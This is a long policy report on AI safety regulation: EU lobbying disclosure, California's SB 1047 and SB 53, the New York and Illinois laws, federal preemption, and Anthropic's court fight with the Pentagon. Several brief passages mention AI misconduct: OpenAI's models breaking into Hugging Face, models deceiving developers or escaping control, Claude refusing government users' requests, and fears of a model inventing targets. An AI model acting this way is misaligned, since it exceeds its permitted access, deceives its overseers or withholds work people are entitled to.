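OpenAI's white paper became public because EU law gives people a right to request documents from the Commission, the Council and the Parliament. The institutions can refuse on grounds that include commercial interests. Lobbyists declare their clients and approximate annual spending in a transparency register, and senior Commission officials and members of Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists. A journalist can therefore see that a meeting took place and request the minutes and any paper the company left behind.

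American rules reveal less about what companies ask for. Federal lobbying reports give the client, the spending, the bills discussed and the chamber or agency contacted, but they do not have to name the officials or state what the company wanted. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so a journalist could request a white paper that a company sent to the Commerce Department, but the same paper sent to a senator would normally stay private. The American system is better in some respects, because lobbyists report their spending every quarter and can face legal penalties for breaking the rules, whereas the main sanction under the EU register is removal from it.

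Disclosure in Europe can still come too late to affect a decision. OpenAI sent its white paper in September 2022, and TIME published it nine months later, six days after Parliament had voted. Legislators still had to hold the final negotiations, but Parliament had already settled its position on the points OpenAI raised.

National rules sometimes make lobbying papers public. Germany requires lobbyists to publish important position papers in its register. One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticized the second draft for "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Meta's confidential paper on the same draft became public through campaigners instead.

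Outsiders can learn less about enforcement than about lobbying. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August requests, and EU institutions can withhold documents to protect an ongoing investigation. If the Commission settles its concerns with a developer privately, voters may hear about the settlement without learning what the company had to change.

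## State safety laws in California and New York

States, not Congress, passed the first US safety statutes for frontier AI developers. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a much lighter bill, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Anthropic put its requests about SB 1047 in writing before the outcome was known, so outsiders can compare them with what legislators adopted.

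### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued a company for inadequate precautions even if nobody had been harmed.

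In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in that form. Its promise of support applied only if legislators made all its amendments. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials could easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It wanted the state to make companies publish safety plans and be honest about them, let the companies decide what the plans contained, and hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

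Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei described the new version as about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August version did |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only over a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Narrowed the state's powers, but let the attorney general seek a court order to enforce any part of the bill |
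| Count the quality of a company's safety plan in judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted this |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another agency |
| Drop the requirement that cloud companies check who buys large amounts of computing | Kept it |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Kept the short deadline |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Left them broad |

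Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Other companies may therefore have influenced the amendments too, but the close match with the July letter makes Anthropic's influence likely.

The changes made the bill less able to prevent a disaster. Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything a company owns, or when the company doubts the danger is real. Anthropic presented the second weakness as an advantage, writing that honest sceptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. But a catastrophe would also hurt people who had no part in that choice. Anthropic's worry about premature rules was reasonable, though the company was also asking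 for the state to have less power over it.

Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this". This fell short of an endorsement, though newspapers often described it as support.

### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, OpenAI also said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, and Google and Meta sent Wiener objections too.

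OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for a federal licensing agency. But Congress was not close to passing such rules, so leaving the matter to Congress meant having no law for the time being. Amodei warned in his letter to Newsom that Congress might not act in time.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and their colleagues called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it required no licence (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Democrats on the US House Science Committee had written to Newsom with serious concerns about the bill. After the amendments, they acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Anthropic had hoped its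 changes would broaden support, but they did not win over these opponents.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message appears in an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a risky setting. He rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

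None of the governor's stated objections matched Anthropic's remaining concerns, such as the whistleblower rules and the powers over auditors. Granting the rest of Anthropic's requests would therefore not have addressed those objections, though the governor may also have had unstated reasons.

### SB 53, a lighter law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53.

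The law's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

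When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of its rules. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the report they publish at release needs little more than basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

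Legislators cut the bill back considerably in 2025 to answer its opponents. The Assembly committee's analysis lists these changes among others:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
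- They let companies keep assessments of internal models out of public view.

A $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. But those fines would have applied only to actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 also penalises companies for failing to file reports or follow their plans.

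The definition of a critical safety incident also became narrower. A developer has to report the theft of its model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this wording, OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, unless the deception category applied.

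SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter more closely than SB 1047 ever did. It leaves the content of the safety plan to the company, enforces honesty about it, allows 15 days for incident reports and leaves out contractors. It also follows the letter's suggestion that companies publish a redacted plan and keep the full version for five years. These similarities don't prove that Anthropic wrote the law, since Newsom's experts also favoured transparency and business groups were pushing for a narrower bill.

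SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, lacks the special liability rule that the company had called the core of its 2024 proposal. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its safety plan, but not for having a weak one.

### Who supported SB 53

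Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to do so. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, companies could be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete.

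OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a federal testing agreement or signed the European code of practice. The law partly met this request by letting a state agency accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of California's, and OpenAI welcomed this after Newsom signed the bill. Meta also spoke favourably of the law after it passed.

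The committee's list of registered opponents includes industry trade associations, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta under their own names. One of the associations is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Together with TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The three groups objected to a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without using their own names, as some members of the climate coalition USCAP had done in 2009.

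Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The law also provides some evidence on whether voluntary pledges lead to legislation. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a press release presenting the bill. This doesn't show that the pledges won votes, but they allowed Wiener to argue that he was asking companies only for what they had already promised.

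### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. The version legislators passed required companies to have safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

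Anthropic took no official position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, the other main sponsor, answered that the bill did not apply to small companies. Amodei has since said Anthropic helped pass the New York law. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's criticism, unless Amodei meant the milder version that the company later welcomed.

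Negotiations considerably weakened New York's RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Technology companies had lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who wanted a text much closer to California's. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

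Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The Daily Herald reports that it passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against.

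| Law | Status | Main developers covered | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Yes | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
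| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The dates for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as variations on one template. The template made it easier for other states to act but also gave Hochul a weaker model to point to when she sought changes to the RAISE Act.

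OpenAI's support in Illinois was a clear change from 2024, when it argued that states should not regulate frontier models at all. A likely explanation is that a company that already has to comply in California and New York needs to do little more to comply with a similar law elsewhere, and matching laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones. But the audit requirement adds a new obligation, so ease of compliance may not fully explain the change.

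### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI might become.

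Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He also wrote that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, because they were among its most important customers, and that it had always preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

The laws support what Amodei said about startups. A new company that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. One that trains its own model has none until the training passes 10²⁶ operations, which takes a great deal of money. After that, its duties are light until its revenue passes $500 million. Business groups complained that the law was too easy on small developers. They told legislators that a company like China's DeepSeek could build a dangerous model and escape the main duties. Newsom's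 experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

The charge would be stronger if it were about harm to Anthropic's large rivals. Kennard's work on climate rules suggests that a company can gain from a regulation that costs its competitors much more, and Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires. But writing reports costs little for companies this large, and the cost hardly grows with sales, so it is unlikely to make rivals raise prices or lose many customers. Any advantage to Anthropic is probably reputational.

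Sacks also overstated Anthropic's responsibility. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and New York's legislature passed its act without Anthropic's endorsement. The accusation of fear-mongering is harder to test because it depends on whether the danger is real and whether Anthropic believes in it. Bengio and Hinton, who did not work for Anthropic, shared the worry. Newsom's experts also shared it, but their view was not fully independent because they partly relied on test results from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

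The record better supports the opposite complaint, that Anthropic obtained lenient rules for itself. In 2024 it asked California to give up powers to intervene before a disaster, and in 2025 it endorsed a law that mostly required what the company was already doing. Its support for mandatory audits in Illinois counts against this view, because Anthropic will have to pay for and undergo them.

### How much the endorsements mattered

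Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 came too late to explain most of the bill's progress. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and an Assembly committee had approved it by 10 to none. More than 50 organisations supported it, including unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations. The endorsement could still have influenced the final votes and the governor.

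Newsom had two new reasons to sign SB 53 in 2025. The bill was based on a report from experts he had chosen, and it dropped most of what industry had disliked about SB 1047. Either reason could have been enough without Anthropic's support. That support probably made signing easier, because it weakened the claim that no serious developer could accept the law. Newsom has not said publicly how much weight he gave it.

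New York's experience suggests that legislators did not need a developer's endorsement to pass a strict bill. Governors were the bigger obstacle, since in both states a governor rejected or scaled back a bill the legislature had approved. The final laws were ones that large companies could accept. If developers had a decisive influence, it was probably over how strict the laws would be.

SB 53 formalised Anthropic's existing practices, so endorsing it required little direct sacrifice and was weak evidence of sincerity. White House hostility made the sacrifice greater than the law's text would suggest, although Anthropic may not have foreseen by how much.

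### Preemption and the durability of the state laws

Before SB 53 passed, Congress nearly banned state AI regulation for ten years. The House approved the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Amodei attacked it in the *New York Times* on 5 June as "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard instead and accepted that it could eventually replace state laws. He therefore opposed preempting state laws without a federal law to replace them, which is a narrower position than defending the states' right to regulate.

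The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to it, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort, voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, collapsed. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also campaigned against the measure, and Blackburn was worried about protections for children and musicians. Amodei's article added an industry voice to an already powerful coalition, and there is no good evidence that it changed votes.

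According to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered reviving the proposal in November 2025 by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's public support. That attempt also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

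An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make legislators more cautious about regulating AI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband funding influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Colorado's original law mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk, so its replacement is only a partial guide to what might happen to SB 53.

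ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The more serious threat to the state laws comes from a federal bill that would go further than they do. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER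 Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the act's preemption clause, which would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

In exchange, the bill would require annual audits nationwide and ongoing assessments of the largest developers by licensed outside bodies. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation of a suspension order. Ordinary violations could bring fines of $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights, even if no one was hurt.

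If Congress passed the bill in that form, SB 53 would lose most of its effect, but much of its content would continue in federal law because the bill uses the same computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A preempted state law can still shape federal law if Congress sets a substantive standard instead of only barring states from acting.

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the next House. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would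 still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

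## Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms

State officials who disagreed with Anthropic could weaken or veto a bill, but the Pentagon was also Anthropic's customer and could punish the company directly. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused contract terms the Pentagon had demanded. Courts have disagreed about whether the government then retaliated or enforced its buying rules. The dispute is unusually well documented because Judge Rita Lin described private emails and a closed meeting in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of her account rests on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not contradict.

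### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic restricted the Pentagon less than its commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

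The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Officials did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two prohibitions.

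### Three months of talks

Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On the surveillance limit, Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would offer Americans little protection. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he considered Claude not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Better models could eventually resolve that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

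The emails were polite. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's military expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Both sides also made their case in public. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News stories described the negotiating positions, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you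 to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both mentioned this "noise" in their emails. Lin's order does not establish who spoke to the reporters.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

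Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

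Anthropic answered publicly on 26 February with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values or exceeded what the technology could safely do, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

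President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

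Federal agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude, the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, puts it on 6 March.

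The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so the vast majority were unaffected. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his broader order, and a cautious contractor could not be sure which version the Pentagon would enforce.

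### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March, while he was still negotiating with the company. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose when it insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and rose further when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

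In the memo, Michael also accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. In a later declaration, he said this referred to an executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

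Finally, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about control: a commander needs to know that a tool will work, and a supplier with its own view of what is permitted makes that less certain. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), after Lin ruled for Anthropic. Thayer wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

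According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who had the authority to set them. The Pentagon's statement would have given Anthropic little assurance, since a later secretary could change those plans without telling anyone.

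The memo's technical claims held up poorly. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. The government did not contradict this evidence, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version. That is difficult to rule out because AI models are hard to inspect, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other suppliers' models.

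Officials also behaved as though they still wanted to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. It is hard to believe that officials seriously feared sabotage from a company whose newest model they were adopting. These events fit better with a wish to gain leverage over Anthropic or to punish it.

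### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both a 2010 law known as Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the first designation, along with the president's and Hegseth's wider bans, in a federal court in San Francisco. It challenged the second the same day in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

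Anthropic did better in San Francisco than in Washington from the start. On 26 March Lin blocked all the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Civilian agencies could use Anthropic's models again, but, as MeriTalk reported, contractors still could not use them on defence contracts.

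### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing people or companies for their speech. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show three things:

- It had engaged in protected speech.
- The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
- The speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response.

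The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael cited the company's statements to the press in a memo as a reason for distrust. Because the private talks had been respectful, she read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure. She noted that officials announced the punishment on social media before they had prepared a legal justification for it.

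The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years without causing concern and nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The measures also went far beyond ending a contract. A ban covering every federal agency, including those with no role in national security, did little to protect military systems.

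Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into or otherwise "subvert" a system. Lin concluded that the law was aimed at hidden attacks and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and he had not done so. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead.

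Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin blocked that ban, the president's ban and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling covers only the measures taken in February and March, not the June export order on Anthropic's models.

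In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) also criticised officials for attacking businesses on social media and making flimsy security allegations against them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court's ruling

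The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. At the hearing in May, both had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box".

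The 2018 law defines supply chain risk in slightly different words. It covers attempts to sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading the company could be a supply chain risk even if it intends no harm.

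Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces the majority's summary of the evidence. According to the majority, Claude had more than once refused government users' requests, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had found the evidence on both points thin. The refusals she described occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

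Katsas accepted that an overly restricted model might fail during an important operation and that an unrestricted one might invent targets for lethal force. He concluded that the president and the secretary, not judges, had to balance those risks.

On retaliation, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning, which depends mainly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority treated Hegseth's insults as weak evidence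 of his legal reasons, and found that his post directly addressed the refusal to grant "all lawful uses".

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which designation? | Under Section 3252 (2010) | Under the 2018 supply chain law |
| What is a supply chain risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control that could disrupt a product's use, whatever the motive |
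| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, because it came too late | Yes, because prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| What can the Pentagon do? | Stop buying Claude, but not impose the wider bans | Exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contracts |

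The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their practical effects. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but Lin's order stops the government from extending that punishment to civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

The courts may have disagreed over motive partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. In the D.C. Circuit, the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. In San Francisco, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial factor, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. When the evidence is mixed, that difference can decide the case. Lin also reviewed the president's and Hegseth's posts as official acts, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower formal decision.

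### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

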